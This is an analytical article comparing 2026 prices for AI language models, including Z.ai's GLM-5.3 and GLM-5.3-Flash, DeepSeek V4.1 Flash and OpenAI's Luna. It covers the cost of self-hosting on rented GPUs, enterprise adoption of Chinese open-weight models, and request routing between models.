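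GLM-5.3-Flash also had cheaper sellers. Doubleword charges $0.08 for input and $0.25 for output if the customer can wait up to 24 hours for results. At those rates the job costs $105, compared with $150 for GPT-6 Luna at its ordinary price.

*Z.ai Raises GLM 5.3 Prices on OpenRouter* (overfeed.news, 2026) reports a still lower price, about $0.04 for input and $0.08 for output, for GLM-5.3-Flash on the OpenRouter marketplace in mid-November. That would bring the bill down to $48, but the price looks as doubtful as the marketplace's listing for GLM-5.3, whose output price more than doubled overnight. The same report also lists GLM-5.2 at a strange combination of $0.007 for input and $6.80 for output.

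### Why the small models cost so little

Z.ai charges about a ninth as much per token for GLM-5.3-Flash as for GLM-5.3. Based on their active parameters, 18 billion for Flash and 40 billion for GLM-5.3, a Flash token should cost a little under half as much.

Part of the remaining difference comes from attention, the step in which a model relates each token to the ones before it. Standard attention compares each new token with every earlier one, so the computation per token grows with the length of the text. GLM-5.3-Flash combines two methods that need less computation. Linear attention keeps a running summary of fixed size, which works well for nearby text. Sparse attention uses a small index to find the relevant earlier passages and skips the rest. Z.ai reports that attention in GLM-5.3-Flash needs a third as much computation as in GLM-5.3.

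The stored results for earlier tokens also take up less than a quarter of the memory. With more free memory, a chip can serve more customers at once, so each pays for a smaller share of the machine. These savings could plausibly explain much of the ninefold price gap, but Z.ai may also earn a higher margin on GLM-5.3.

DeepSeek used a different design for V4.1 Flash, which has 552 billion parameters but uses only 8 billion to read a token of input and 16 billion to write a token of output (DeepSeek, 2026). Reading a token therefore takes half as much computation as writing one, which suits agents that read far more than they write. The model's stored results take a quarter of the chip memory and an eighth of the disk space that V4 Flash's did. Yotta Labs puts their size at 890 bytes per token, so a million tokens of history would fit in less than a gigabyte.

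Cheap storage lets DeepSeek offer an unusually large caching discount. It charges a fiftieth as much for cached input as for uncached input, compared with a tenth at OpenAI and a fifth at Z.ai. The effect on an agent's bill can be estimated from the tokens that GLM-5.3-Flash used in version 5.0.2 of the index, 9.74 billion of input and 124 million of output, assuming that 95 percent of the input came from the cache.

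| Model | Cost of the same tokens |
|---|---:|
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, off-peak | $175 |
| GPT-6 Luna | $203 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, peak | $350 |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | $413 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | $431 |
| GLM-5.3 | $3,633 |

GLM-5.3-Flash loses almost all of its price advantage over GPT-5.6 Luna here, because most of the bill is for cached input. DeepSeek gains the most and is cheaper than even GPT-6 Luna outside peak hours. Real bills would differ because the models would use different numbers of tokens for the same work.

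### Busy hours and scarce chips

DeepSeek's peak rates are a sign that it is short of computing power at certain times. Charging half as much off-peak moves flexible work to hours when machines would otherwise sit idle, and those extra requests cost DeepSeek little beyond electricity. DeepSeek describes the policy as a way to balance demand. Z.ai's coding subscriptions similarly count off-peak use at half the normal rate.

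Z.ai has also turned to Chinese chips. Before releasing GLM-5.3-Flash, it offered the model anonymously on two developer services and ran all of that traffic on Chinese hardware. Each chip has limited memory and computing power, so Z.ai's engineers wrote special software, stored numbers in fewer bits and divided the work among separate groups of machines. They tripled performance compared with their first attempt. The company hasn't named the supplier. Huawei, China's best-known maker of AI chips, is an obvious guess.

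Z.ai says the cost per token on these chips is now comparable to that on mainstream NVIDIA chips. If so, Chinese hardware doesn't explain why the model is cheap. The hardware mainly gives Z.ai more capacity than it could get from NVIDIA chips alone, which should ease the pressure to raise prices.

On 18 September, Z.ai released GLM-5.3-FlashX, which generates up to 200 tokens per second and is priced at 2.5 times GLM-5.3-Flash. 东方财富网's *“大模型第一股”，股价大涨！宣布新版本涨价* (2026) reported that demand kept exceeding expectations and that Z.ai was adding computing capacity. If the multiple applies to its dollar prices, FlashX costs about $0.38 per million input tokens and $1.25 per million output tokens. The billion-token job would then cost $500, compared with $320 on Luna, so customers who need the extra speed would lose the price advantage of GLM-5.3-Flash.

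### Z.ai's price rises

Z.ai's large models became more expensive during 2026. In March, GLM-5 cost $1.00 for input, $0.20 for cached input and $3.20 for output, according to the price tracker *सार्वजनिक LLM API मूल्य*. By August, GLM-5.3 cost $1.40 for input (40 percent more), $0.26 for cached input (30 percent more) and $4.40 for output (about 38 percent more).

The price has probably risen even more since the previous generation. AWS charges $0.60 and $2.20 for GLM 4.7. It sells GLM 5 at exactly Z.ai's price, so it may have matched Z.ai's price for GLM 4.7 too. If so, the input price of Z.ai's main model more than doubled in two steps.

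At least part of the increase came in April with GLM-5.1. CnTechPost's *Zhipu open-sources flagship GLM-5.1 model and raises prices* reported, based on OpenRouter's listings, that Z.ai had raised its prices by "another 10%". A 10 percent rise is too small to account for the change from $1.00 to $1.40, so either there were other increases or the 10 percent applies to a different starting price. CnTechPost also said cached tokens for coding now cost nearly as much with GLM-5.1 as with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6, which it called a first for a Chinese model.

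Z.ai said GLM-5.1 could work on one task for more than eight hours. The model's greater capability and the large amount of computing power used by long agent tasks are both plausible reasons for the April price rise, but the clearest public explanation for any of Z.ai's higher prices is the strong demand reported with FlashX.

Prices have since levelled off. GLM-5.2 kept GLM-5.1's price, according to SemiAnalysis' *Inference Dashboard*. IT之家's *GLM-5.4 API 上线智谱开放平台，价格与上代模型一致* (2026) reported that Z.ai released GLM-5.4 on 2 December at the same price as its predecessor, although the company says it performs like models with two to three trillion parameters. On 3 December, ModelIndex.ai's *GLM 5.4 API Pricing & Speed* (2026) showed most of the seven sellers charging $1.40 and $4.40, and one charging $1.20 and $4.00.

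In April, Willison noted that DeepSeek's V4 Pro cost $1.74 for input and $3.48 for output. By September, its peak rates were $1.32 for input and $3.96 for output, and its off-peak rates were half that. DeepSeek then announced that it would send all V4 Pro requests to the much cheaper V4.1 Flash, but dropped the plan before it took effect.

OpenAI cut Luna's price while Z.ai raised the price of its large models. In March, the billion-token job would have cost $1,320 on GLM-5, less than the $1,600 it cost on Luna when Luna launched in the summer. By September, the job cost $1,840 on GLM-5.3 and $320 on Luna. Most of that reversal came from OpenAI's cut, and the rest came from Z.ai's increases.

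### Whether the low prices cover costs

In 2025, Z.ai had a net loss of 4.72 billion yuan, about 6.5 times its revenue of 724 million yuan (about $106 million), according to CnTechPost. Like OpenAI's losses, this shows little about the margin on each token, because CnTechPost attributed the growing loss to research and development.

Independent hosts' prices are better evidence of what it costs to serve GLM-5.3-Flash. These hosts don't have research budgets like Z.ai's, and they have to pay for the machines that run the model. If $0.15 and $0.50 were far below the cost of serving it, so many companies probably wouldn't sell it. Doubleword matches Z.ai's price for immediate answers and charges about half that for work that can wait. Some hosts may be selling at a loss to attract customers, as DeepInfra's promotion on V4.1 Flash might suggest, but they probably aren't all doing so.

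DeepSeek attributes its September price cut to lower serving costs, and the smaller cache and fewer active parameters make that credible. The reason for its August price rise is less clear. DeepSeek may have been losing money on V4 Flash at $0.14 and $0.28, or it may have had more customers than its chips could handle, which can push prices up even when every token is profitable.

The prices of the small models therefore probably cover the cost of running them, at least on well-used machines, but may not cover the cost of developing them. A host can download GLM-5.3-Flash for free and charge just enough to pay for its hardware, while Z.ai also has to pay for the research behind the model. This gives Z.ai a reason to charge more for its large models, sell subscriptions and seek a share of the revenue from clouds such as AWS.

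## Running the weights on rented or owned hardware

Friar's phrase "on a cloud layer" excludes companies that run GLM-5.3 themselves and pay for hardware time instead of tokens, but 北向牧风 interpreted the remark in investor notes as covering them too. That broader claim mostly holds for companies that rent GPUs, but it is weaker for very large companies that own their GPUs and keep them busy.

SemiAnalysis' *Cost per million tokens* gives the basic sum:

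cost per million tokens = hourly cost of the machine / millions of tokens it produces per hour

CloudPrice lists an AWS machine with eight NVIDIA B300 GPUs at $142.42 an hour. To match Z.ai's output price of $4.40 per million tokens, the machine would have to generate 32.4 million tokens an hour, or about 9,000 a second. Matching Luna's $1.20 would take 118.7 million an hour, or about 33,000 a second.

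These targets cover only output. Z.ai and OpenAI also charge for input, so a fair comparison has to include the input the machine processes.

### How fast the machine runs

SemiAnalysis measures speeds with InferenceX, the benchmark OpenAI used for its Jalapeño chip. The test closest to ordinary office work is in SemiAnalysis' *Running GLM-5 on B300*. It ran GLM-5, an older model about the same size as GLM-5.3, on requests with about 8,000 tokens of input and 1,000 of output. Each GPU handled 2,988 tokens per second, input and output combined, with the weights compressed to four bits and each user receiving 50 tokens per second.

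Eight GPUs would therefore handle about 23,900 tokens per second, about 2,700 of them output. Matching Z.ai's price would require more than three times that output, and matching Luna's would require twelve times as much.

The machine compares much better when input tokens are counted too. The billion-token job from the earlier price comparison has nearly the same mix of input and output as this test. A fully loaded machine would take about 13 hours to run it, which would cost $1,820 at AWS's hourly price. Z.ai charges $1,840 for the same job and Luna costs $320, so the machine only just matches Z.ai and costs 5.7 times as much as Luna.

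The result also depends on how long users are willing to wait. A GPU that serves more people at once produces more tokens in total, but each person's answer arrives more slowly. At 100 tokens per second per user, GLM-5's throughput fell by half, which would raise the cost of the job to about $3,570. At the highest throughput SemiAnalysis measured, 4,942 tokens per second per GPU, the job would cost about $1,100.

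### What an hour of hardware costs

AWS's on-demand price is high compared with other ways of getting the same hardware. AWS's *Amazon EC2 Capacity Blocks for ML pricing* lists the same machine at $112.32 an hour for customers who reserve a block of time and pay up front. In May, Holori's *AWS p6-b300.48xlarge Price* showed $61.52 an hour for customers who commit to that family of machines for three years. Outside AWS, SemiAnalysis' *Running GLM-5.3 on B300* puts the retail rental price at $4.25 per GPU-hour, or $34 an hour for eight GPUs. It estimates that a cloud company buying in very large volumes pays $2.26 per GPU-hour to own and run the GPUs itself.

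The next table applies these prices to the 13-hour job. The last two columns show how much of the machine's capacity a company would have to use, on average, to match each seller's bill.

| Eight B300 GPUs | Per hour | Cost of the job at full load | Load needed to match Z.ai | Load needed to match Luna |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| AWS, on demand | $142.42 | $1,820 | 99% | impossible |
| AWS, reserved block | $112.32 | $1,436 | 78% | impossible |
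| AWS, three-year commitment | $61.52 | $786 | 43% | impossible |
| Retail rental | $34.00 | $435 | 24% | impossible |
| Owned at very large volume | $18.08 | $231 | 13% | 72% |

At 50 tokens per second per user, only the largest owners can run the weights for less than GPT-5.6 Luna's $320. If the work can run overnight at the highest measured throughput, the retail rental is also cheaper than GPT-5.6 Luna, at about $263. But GPT-6 Luna now does the job for $150, and only the large owner running at that peak throughput would pay less, about $140.

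The three-year commitment is risky because it costs about $1.6 million for one machine, and a customer locked into it gains nothing from price cuts like Luna's.

A company can also avoid the B300s, which CloudPrice suggests because it assumes uncompressed weights. The 8-bit version fits on eight older H200s, according to *GLM-5.3 GPU Cloud* (2026), a guide from the GPU rental company Spheron. Spheron charged $38.96 an hour for the eight H200s in late November.

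### Idle machines

At half load, the $1,820 job costs $3,640. A company that fills its machine during a 40-hour working week but pays for all 168 hours uses 24 percent of the machine's capacity and pays more than four times as much per token as at full load. On the $34 rental, 24 percent use is just enough to match Z.ai's price.

Actual use is often lower still, because requests don't arrive evenly even during office hours. Patil (2026), in *Beyond Per-Token Pricing*, found that the same H100 hardware cost from $0.21 to $15.25 per million output tokens, depending on load. Light to moderate business use made tokens 2.5 to 24 times as expensive. Patil also found that public cost calculators take the load as given, some with an unstated assumption of 100 percent, so they tend to underestimate the cost of self-hosting.

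Hosts have an advantage here because they can combine the traffic of many customers whose busy hours differ. A company running its own service has to buy enough hardware for its busiest hour. It may also want a second machine in case the first fails, and if the spare otherwise sits idle, the cost per token doubles again.

### Agents and re-sent input

In SemiAnalysis' newer tests, GLM-5.3 looks far cheaper to run. Each B300 GPU handled 34,534 tokens per second with 4-bit weights, again at 50 tokens per second per user. Eight would handle about 276,000, more than eight times the target for matching Luna.

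However, almost none of those tokens are output. The tests replay AgentX, a set of recorded sessions from Anthropic's coding tool Claude Code. SemiAnalysis' *AgentX Methodology* puts the median request at 142,016 input tokens and 444 output tokens. If that ratio holds for the whole workload, eight GPUs generate about 860 output tokens per second, a tenth of the 9,000 needed to match Z.ai on output alone.

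Most of the input is also re-sent history, and *AgentX* (Quilici, Shan and Ibarra, 2026) reports that more than 95 percent of the input comes from the cache. The table below shows the price of a billion tokens of this mix, assuming 95 percent of the input is cached.

| Way of running a billion agent tokens | Cost |
|---|---:|
| GLM-5.3 from Z.ai | $330 |
| GLM-5.3 on eight B300s, AWS on demand | $143 |
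| GLM-5.3 on eight B300s, retail rental | $34 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | $33 |
| GLM-5.3 on eight B300s, owned at very large volume | $18 |
| GPT-6 Luna | $16 |

For agents, self-hosting costs far less than Z.ai charges, even on AWS's most expensive terms. Z.ai's price of $0.26 per million cached tokens seems to be well above the cost of serving them on a busy machine. A fully loaded rental costs about the same as using GPT-5.6 Luna.

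The hardware figures may be optimistic. Some large set-ups use one group of GPUs to process prompts and another to generate answers, and SemiAnalysis' *Llama 3.3 70B · Performance per Dollar* states that its cost figures for such set-ups count only one of the two groups. The GLM-5.3 tests also include systems that span several machines, so a company with a single machine may not reach the same speed.

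Still, results from NVIDIA, which sells the GPUs, are in the same range. In NVIDIA's *GLM-5.3/5.2*, each B200, a slightly older GPU, generated 190 to 324 tokens per second, with each user receiving about 60 per second. The prompts were a little under half as long as AgentX's. Each H200 generated 61 to 84 tokens per second. At Spheron's price for eight H200s, a typical request in that test, with 64,000 tokens of input and 400 of output, would cost 0.6 to 0.9 cents at full load. With NVIDIA's 90 percent cache rate, the same request would cost 2.6 cents from Z.ai and 0.3 cents with GPT-5.6 Luna.

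### GLM-5.3-Flash

Z.ai's smaller model, GLM-5.3-Flash, needs much less hardware than GLM-5.3. The guide *zai-org/GLM-5.3-Flash*, from the developers of vLLM, a widely used program for running models, lists the model's 8-bit weights at about 306 gibibytes (roughly 330 gigabytes). Four H200s have enough memory for that, and Spheron rents them for $19.48 an hour, half the price of the eight that GLM-5.3 needs.

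Counting output alone, those four GPUs would have to generate about 4,500 tokens per second to match Luna's $1.20, and about 10,800 to match Z.ai's $0.50 for Flash. vLLM's tests on four GB300s, a newer and faster GPU, imply about 5,300 tokens per second with 64 simultaneous requests, excluding the time spent reading prompts. Cheaper H200s would probably be slower. Flash on rented GPUs might therefore come close to GPT-5.6 Luna's price, but Z.ai and other hosts sell the same model so cheaply that few companies would save money by running it themselves.

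### Staff and software

Running open weights quickly takes engineering work that doesn't come with them. Fixstars (2026), a company that sells a machine for running models on a customer's premises, first loaded GLM-5.1 onto eight H200s and found it far too slow to be practical, so its engineers had to rework how it ran. Helix, another AI company, tried GLM-5.3-Flash on its own workstation-class GPUs when the model came out. The company measured 63.7 tokens per second for a single request, but judged that the software wasn't yet ready for production on those GPUs.

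Quilici and colleagues describe a small change to SGLang, a program for running models, that raised output on one heavy agent workload by 27 percent. The change stopped SGLang from preparing new code for each prompt length. A host can spread the cost of such engineering work over thousands of customers, while a company with one machine pays for all of it.

*The Real Cost of AI Inference in 2026*, a post on a vendor's blog, describes an unnamed healthcare team that spent $4,300 a month on rented GPUs and $6,100 on engineers' hours. The case is thinly documented, but the total of $10,400 would pay for more than 32 of the billion-token jobs on GPT-5.6 Luna.

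Staff costs matter less for a larger operation. Renting a machine with eight B300s at the retail price costs about $24,800 a month. If engineers cost another $6,100 a month, a company would need to run about 17 jobs a month, each of a billion tokens, to beat Z.ai's prices, or about 30 if it also rented a spare machine. One machine can run about 57 such jobs a month. GPT-5.6 Luna would do all 57 for about $18,300, which is less than the rent on one machine.

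Larger users can also run more efficient hardware. SemiAnalysis' *Fastest GPU for GLM-5.3* measured three times as many tokens per GPU on a linked system of 72 GB300s as on B300s when each user received 125 tokens per second. AWS rents out a similar system with 72 older GPUs for $762 an hour, or more than half a million dollars a month, and only a very large user could keep it busy.

### Published break-even estimates

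Studies of self-hosting often use expensive models for comparison. *A Cost-Benefit Analysis of On-Premise Large Language Model Deployment* (Pan, Chodnekar and colleagues, 2025) calculates how long a company would take to recover the price of its GPUs. A 32-billion-parameter model on a $2,000 consumer GPU took 0.3 to 2.3 months. GLM-4.5, an ancestor of GLM-5.3, on $90,000 of hardware took 6.5 months if the alternative was Claude Opus 4 and 51.5 months if it was GPT-5.

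Luna's prices of $0.20 and $1.20 lengthen the break-even period in the same formula to about 21 months for the small model and more than 45 years for GLM-4.5. The study uses older A100 GPUs for the larger models, which makes self-hosting look worse than it would on current hardware. But it also leaves out staff costs and assumes the machines run at full capacity throughout working hours.

Spheron's guide makes self-hosting GLM-5.3 look expensive, even though the company rents out the hardware. Spheron assumes that an eight-GPU machine generates only 175 tokens per second, which puts the cost at $33 to $61 per million output tokens. It says self-hosting becomes cheaper than Z.ai above 3.36 billion output tokens a month, but one machine at that speed could generate only about 450 million. NVIDIA's tests suggest that the real speed is at least three times what Spheron assumes, and Spheron also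 leaves out what Z.ai would charge for input tokens.

### When self-hosting pays

A company that wants GLM-5.3 specifically, and has heavy agent traffic around the clock, can save a lot compared with Z.ai's list price by running the model itself. The saving is smaller if the company could instead use a cheaper host such as GMI Cloud, which charges half as much as Z.ai. If Luna can do the work, renting machines rarely saves money.

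Pan and colleagues note that large companies often already run GPUs for other purposes. If a company owns GPUs that would otherwise sit idle at night, the extra cost of running a model on them is mainly electricity and some engineering time, and even Luna's prices may not beat that.

Running a small model is also promising. A company can train one further on its own examples until it does a single job well, such as sorting insurance claims, and run it on one inexpensive GPU. The model only has to handle enough work to recover the few thousand dollars spent on the GPU, plus the cost of training and upkeep.

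Some companies have data that must stay on their own machines. They can't use Luna at any price, so they need to compare only the open-weight models they could run themselves.

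## Competition for business customers

By September 2026, many companies were questioning their AI spending. Tinder, the dating app, had expected in January to spend about $1 million over the year, but by July it was on course for $10 million. Its chief technology officer, Vinay Kuruvila, did not want another tenfold rise, according to 机器之心's *OpenAI们被嫌死贵，美国大厂转向开源模型，中国成最大赢家* (2026), which draws on a Financial Times report. PYMNTS's *Soaring AI Costs Push Enterprise Buyers to Cheaper Chinese Models* (2026), also citing the Financial Times, had warned in June that customers' efforts to control costs could slow growth at OpenAI and Anthropic.

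As OpenAI prepared to go public, investors had reason to ask whether cost-conscious customers would leave for open-weight models, which many buyers assumed were cheaper. Friar's comparison of Luna with GLM-5.3 gave those customers a reason to stay. Justin Summerville of OpenRouter put Chinese open models at 60 to 90 percent below the leading models from Anthropic and OpenAI, according to a July CNBC report relayed in 许's *便宜又能打！美国企业越来越爱用中国AI，OpenRouter平台占比一度达到46%*. By September, Luna's rates were about 95 percent below those of Sol, OpenAI's own larger model. A Sol customer could therefore save even more by switching to Luna, if Luna was good enough for the work, and OpenAI would keep the customer, though with less revenue.

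### OpenAI's business revenue

Friar told the conference that business revenue had grown 32 percent from June to July, while OpenAI's overall annualized revenue grew 20 percent. Hu also reported that business and consumer revenue were roughly equal by the middle of the year, though OpenAI had not expected this until the end of the year. In January the split had been about 40 percent business and 60 percent consumer.

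Reports disagree about what the 20 percent measures. IT之家's *7月环比增32%，弗莱尔称OpenAI企业业务收入已超消费者业务* (2026), based on CNBC's account of an August presentation to shareholders, reports it as growth in consumer revenue. 杨, relaying CNBC's later report from the Goldman Sachs conference, agrees with Hu that it was growth in overall revenue. If business and consumer revenue were equal in June, 20 percent overall growth would mean consumer revenue grew only about 8 percent, while 20 percent consumer growth would mean overall revenue grew about 26 percent. In both cases, business revenue had passed consumer revenue by July, as Friar told the shareholders.

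The 32 percent revenue growth also covers only one month, which was unusual because OpenAI put the GPT-5.6 models on general sale in July. At that rate, revenue would multiply by 28 in a year. Luna's price cut can't have contributed much, since it came on 30 July. The figure shows that businesses were buying more from OpenAI, but not that they were buying Luna instead of GLM-5.3.

OpenAI told Fortune that its annualized business revenue doubled in the third quarter (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI’s revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating after GPT-6.2’s disappointing debut*). In early November, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said that businesses provided more than half of revenue (吕, 2026, *OpenAI企业收入过半，2027年将做好上市准备*). But total annualized revenue was roughly $50 billion at the end of November, about the same as two months earlier and 20 percent below the company's internal target, according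 to Wall Street Journal sources whom Forlini cites. Those sources partly blamed the poor reception of GPT-6.2.

Annualized revenue is a projection, and OpenAI declined to tell Fortune how it calculates its own. Landymore (2026), in *OpenAI’s Revenue Is Flattening Out Right When It Desperately Needs Growth*, describes annualized revenue as revenue from active subscriptions plus a year's worth of usage estimated from recent data. Under that method, a price cut lowers the figure immediately unless usage rises enough to compensate. GPT-6 Luna went on sale at half its predecessor's price or less in late September, just before the plateau began. Its lower price may have contributed a little to the plateau, although Luna's share of OpenAI's revenue isn't public and Landymore's explanation is that customers had not increased their spending.

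### How much business use Chinese models have

Estimates of Chinese models' share of business use range from under 4 percent to more than half, depending on which users are counted and whether use is measured in money or tokens.

At the beginning of the year, large companies showed little interest in open models. *Leaders, gainers and unexpected winners in the Enterprise AI arms race* (Wang, Kahl and Xu, 2026) surveyed 100 companies from the Global 2000, a list of the world's largest public companies. The Decoder reported that 78 percent of them used OpenAI's models in production and that more than a third preferred closed models, a share that was growing. Andreessen Horowitz, the investment firm behind the survey, has invested in OpenAI.

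Menlo Ventures' *2026* (2026) reports a more recent survey, in which open models had 19 percent of usage, up from 11 percent a year earlier, but only 4 percent of spending, down from 6 percent. The polling company Morning Consult conducted the survey for Menlo, a venture capital firm, from 8 September, the day Friar spoke, to 26 September. It questioned nearly 400 American business decision-makers who were together responsible for more than $4 billion of AI spending.

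Most of that 4 percent went to Chinese models. 岳 (2026), in *全球企业AI支出达1768亿美元，三年翻了100倍！*, puts their share of open-model spending at 89 percent: 61 percent for Moonshot's Kimi, 15 percent for DeepSeek, 11 percent for Z.ai's GLM and 3 percent for Alibaba's Qwen (the shares don't add up exactly because of rounding). Chinese models therefore had about 3.6 percent of all model spending, and GLM had less than half a percent. OpenAI had 31 percent of what businesses spent on access to models through their own software, and Anthropic had 55 percent.

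The gap between usage and spending is mostly due to price. 观察者网's *美国企业开源模型账单，89%付给中国AI* (2026) gives the average price in Menlo Ventures' data as $0.13 per million tokens for open models and $0.70 for closed ones. At those prices, open models' 19 percent share of tokens would account for 4.2 percent of spending, close to the published 4 percent.

Luna is a closed model, but it costs about a tenth as much as the open model GLM-5.3 for coding agents, so it doesn't fit the division between cheap open models and expensive closed ones. Buyers who compared only average prices would miss the cheapest closed models.

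Menlo Ventures' finding that spending goes to the most capable models favors its investment in Anthropic, but data from Vercel's gateway show a similar gap. According to Constellation Research's *Open-Weight Models Are Gaining Ground in Enterprise AI* (2026), open-weight models handled 29 percent of Vercel's tokens in June but accounted for less than 4 percent of the spending. By 22 August, their share of tokens had reached 62 percent. Only about one in eight of Vercel's enterprise customers used an open-weight model in production in June, so a minority of customers may account for much of the traffic.

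Payment records suggest that adoption of open models was growing from a low base. *Chinese open-source AI is starting to win over U.S. businesses* (Nolan, 2026) cited data from Ramp, which provides corporate cards and expense software. Among Ramp customers that paid for AI, 6.1 percent paid a platform that hosts open models in July, up from 4.5 percent in January. Anthropic had 43.5 percent of these customers and OpenAI had 39.7 percent. The platforms host both American and Chinese models, but the measure probably misses companies that use a Chinese model on Bedrock, because they pay AWS. DeepSeek had topped Ramp's list of trending suppliers in June, according to *More US firms turn to China's DeepSeek over pricey Silicon Valley AI* (Shen, 2026).

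The highest figures for Chinese models come from the OpenRouter marketplace. 凤凰网's *狂降95%成本！美国大厂疯狂“白嫖”中国AI，背后真相却让人心酸* (2026) reported that users worldwide sent 210 trillion tokens through OpenRouter in the week of 2 to 8 November, and that Chinese models handled 55 percent of them. Chinese models had been ahead of American ones for 28 weeks. Among American companies alone, the Chinese share was above 30 percent every week from 8 February until CNBC's report in July, and peaked at 46 percent.

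| Who was counted | Measure | Result |
|---|---|---:|
| Nearly 400 US business decision-makers, September | Chinese models' share of model spending | about 3.6% |
| The same group | Open models' share of usage | 19% |
| Ramp customers that pay for AI, July | Share paying a platform that hosts open models | 6.1% |
| Vercel gateway users, 22 August | Open-weight models' share of tokens | 62% |
| US companies on OpenRouter, February to July | Chinese models' weekly share of tokens | 30% to 46% |
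| All OpenRouter users, 2–8 November | Chinese models' share of tokens | 55% |

OpenRouter and Vercel attract developers who want to switch easily between models. A large company that uses only OpenAI can buy directly and has little need for either service, so traffic on the two services probably overstates Chinese models' share of business use. Agents also send 80 percent of the tokens on OpenRouter, according to Menlo Ventures, and one long agent task can use more tokens than thousands of short questions.

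For American businesses in general, Menlo Ventures' figures are the best of these. They suggest that Chinese models account for a meaningful share of the work but very little of the spending. DeepSeek's revenue is consistent with this. The company took in about $71 million in the first seven months of 2026, or roughly $120 million a year, according to The Information's figures in Nolan's article. OpenAI's annualized revenue is about 400 times that. DeepSeek's revenue understates total spending on its models, because some of that money goes to other companies that host them.

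### Companies that switched

Lindy, an AI start-up in San Francisco with 25 employees, moved its traffic from Anthropic's Claude to DeepSeek V4 in June. Its monthly bill for model access had grown larger than its payroll. 凤凰网 reports that the change cut the cost of running models by about 95 percent, with the same success rate and slightly slower responses. Flo Crivello, the chief executive, expected to save millions of dollars.

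Coinbase, the cryptocurrency exchange, made GLM 5.2 and Kimi K2.7 the default models for its engineers. It moved routine work such as code review and document summaries off the leading models from OpenAI and Anthropic, and its AI spending fell by almost half even as token use kept growing quickly. The company did not have to lower its engineers' usage limits, which 91 percent of the engineers had never reached.

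The companies reported these savings themselves, and the figures compare Chinese models with more expensive American ones. Lindy switched before Luna was on general sale. It might have saved a similar amount by waiting for Luna, if Luna could do the work, because Luna's September prices were more than 90 percent below Claude Sonnet 5's standard prices of $3 and $15. Coinbase is the closest case to Friar's comparison. GLM 5.2 only matched Luna's index score in July and now costs about eight times as much per task, so Coinbase has a good reason to test Luna.

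Price matters less to companies that want to train a model further. Thomson Reuters built its Thomson-1 model on a system it had adapted from Alibaba's Qwen, and planned to use Thomson-1 for document review that had previously run on Claude. Harvey, a legal technology firm whose investors include OpenAI, trained its Tenet model on top of Kimi K3 and said that Tenet did better than Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol on complex legal work. Harvey had previously customized closed models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, so customization doesn't require open weights, but they give a company more control over the result.

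Cursor, which makes a coding tool, built its Composer 2 model on Kimi K2.5, according to 凤凰网's *美国AI风投报告，前三名全是中国模型* (2026). Few businesses train existing models further. In Menlo Ventures' survey, 10 percent of AI developers did so in 2026, up from 6 percent the year before, and 91 percent of those relied on an outside partner.

Public examples of businesses moving to Luna are rarer. Hu's report names no customer behind the tenfold rise in the use of Luna, and Willison's switch from a Google model involved only a demonstration site.

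### Routing

Many companies use several models rather than replacing one with another, and route each request to the cheapest one that can handle it. The routing software, often called a gateway, sits between the company's applications and the models. It can follow a simple rule, such as sending all summarization requests to Luna, or use a small model to estimate how hard each request is. It can also try a cheap model first and call a stronger one if the answer fails a check.

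Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026) lists routine coding, summarization, data extraction and customer service as typical work for the cheaper models. Raffi Krikorian, Mozilla's chief technology officer, told Axios that these models can cost up to 50 times less. One investor expected open-source models to eventually handle 95 percent of business requests. Menlo Ventures found in September that they accounted for 19 percent of usage.

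The telephone company AT&T processes about 45 billion tokens a day and runs roughly 40 percent of its AI work on open models, a share it aims to raise to 70 percent within a year, 机器之心 reported. At Menlo Ventures' average prices, moving another 30 percent of the tokens from closed to open models would save about $2.8 million a year. The open models need not be Chinese. SmartBear, a software company, was still testing whether open-weight models would save enough money to justify routing some requests to them, according to *Companies kick the tires on open-weight models amid AI cost crunches* (Kulp, 2026). Scott Likens, an AI executive at the consulting firm PwC, told Kulp that clients often brought up open-weight models but that he hadn't yet seen them used at scale.

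The effect on a bill is easy to see with the earlier job of a billion input tokens and 100 million output tokens. Suppose that 90 percent of it is routine and 10 percent is hard, and that every model uses the same number of tokens. At September list prices, the company would pay:

| Model for routine work | Model for hard work | Bill |
|---|---|---:|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-5.6 Sol | $6,000 |
| GLM-5.3 | GPT-5.6 Sol | $2,256 |
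| GPT-5.6 Luna | GPT-5.6 Sol | $888 |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | GPT-5.6 Sol | $780 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | GLM-5.3 | $472 |

Using Luna for the routine work and Sol for the hard tenth costs $888, which is 85 percent less than using Sol for everything. GLM-5.3-Flash would cost 38 percent less than Luna if each did the whole job, but replacing Luna with Flash for the routine work cuts the $888 bill by only 12 percent, because two-thirds of it pays for Sol. A company that already uses Luna and Sol might reasonably decide that the extra saving isn't worth another supplier and another security review.

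The last row of the table shows why Luna and GLM-5.3 are only partial substitutes. They compete for work that either can do, but on harder work GLM-5.3 is closer to Sol, which it trailed by one point on the Intelligence Index. A company could use Luna for routine requests and GLM-5.3 for difficult ones, and Friar's claim would give it no reason to drop either model.

Switching models in the middle of a routed task adds expense, because a cache works only for the model that created it and the new model has to process the whole history as fresh input. At Z.ai's prices, 100,000 tokens of history cost 14 cents as fresh input to GLM-5.3, compared with 2.6 cents from its own cache. Choosing one model for a whole task is therefore usually cheaper than choosing one for each step. A router can also mistakenly send a hard request to a model that gets it wrong.

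Large users appear to find it worthwhile to route requests among several models. Vercel found that teams sending 100 to 1,000 requests a month regularly used an average of one model, while those sending 100,000 to a million used eight and those sending more than 10 million used 35. A company that already uses dozens of models can add Luna or drop GLM-5.3 without changing its whole system, so neither OpenAI nor Z.ai can count on keeping that company's business if prices change.

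This flexibility also weakens the argument that open models will inevitably take over routine work. According to a commentary in Fortune (2026), the "commodity lane" belongs to efficient open models, and closed models without a clear advantage in capability have no place. Luna has no such advantage over GLM-5.3-Flash, but it is cheap enough to compete for the same work.

### How rivals responded on price

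The average price of open models fell from $0.45 to $0.13 per million tokens in the year to September, according to 财联社's *Anthropic投资人：美国企业的开源支出账单近9成流向中国公司* (2026). Z.ai raised the price of its large models over much of that period, so not every developer was cutting prices. Some of the fall presumably came from customers choosing smaller models and from agents using more cached input.

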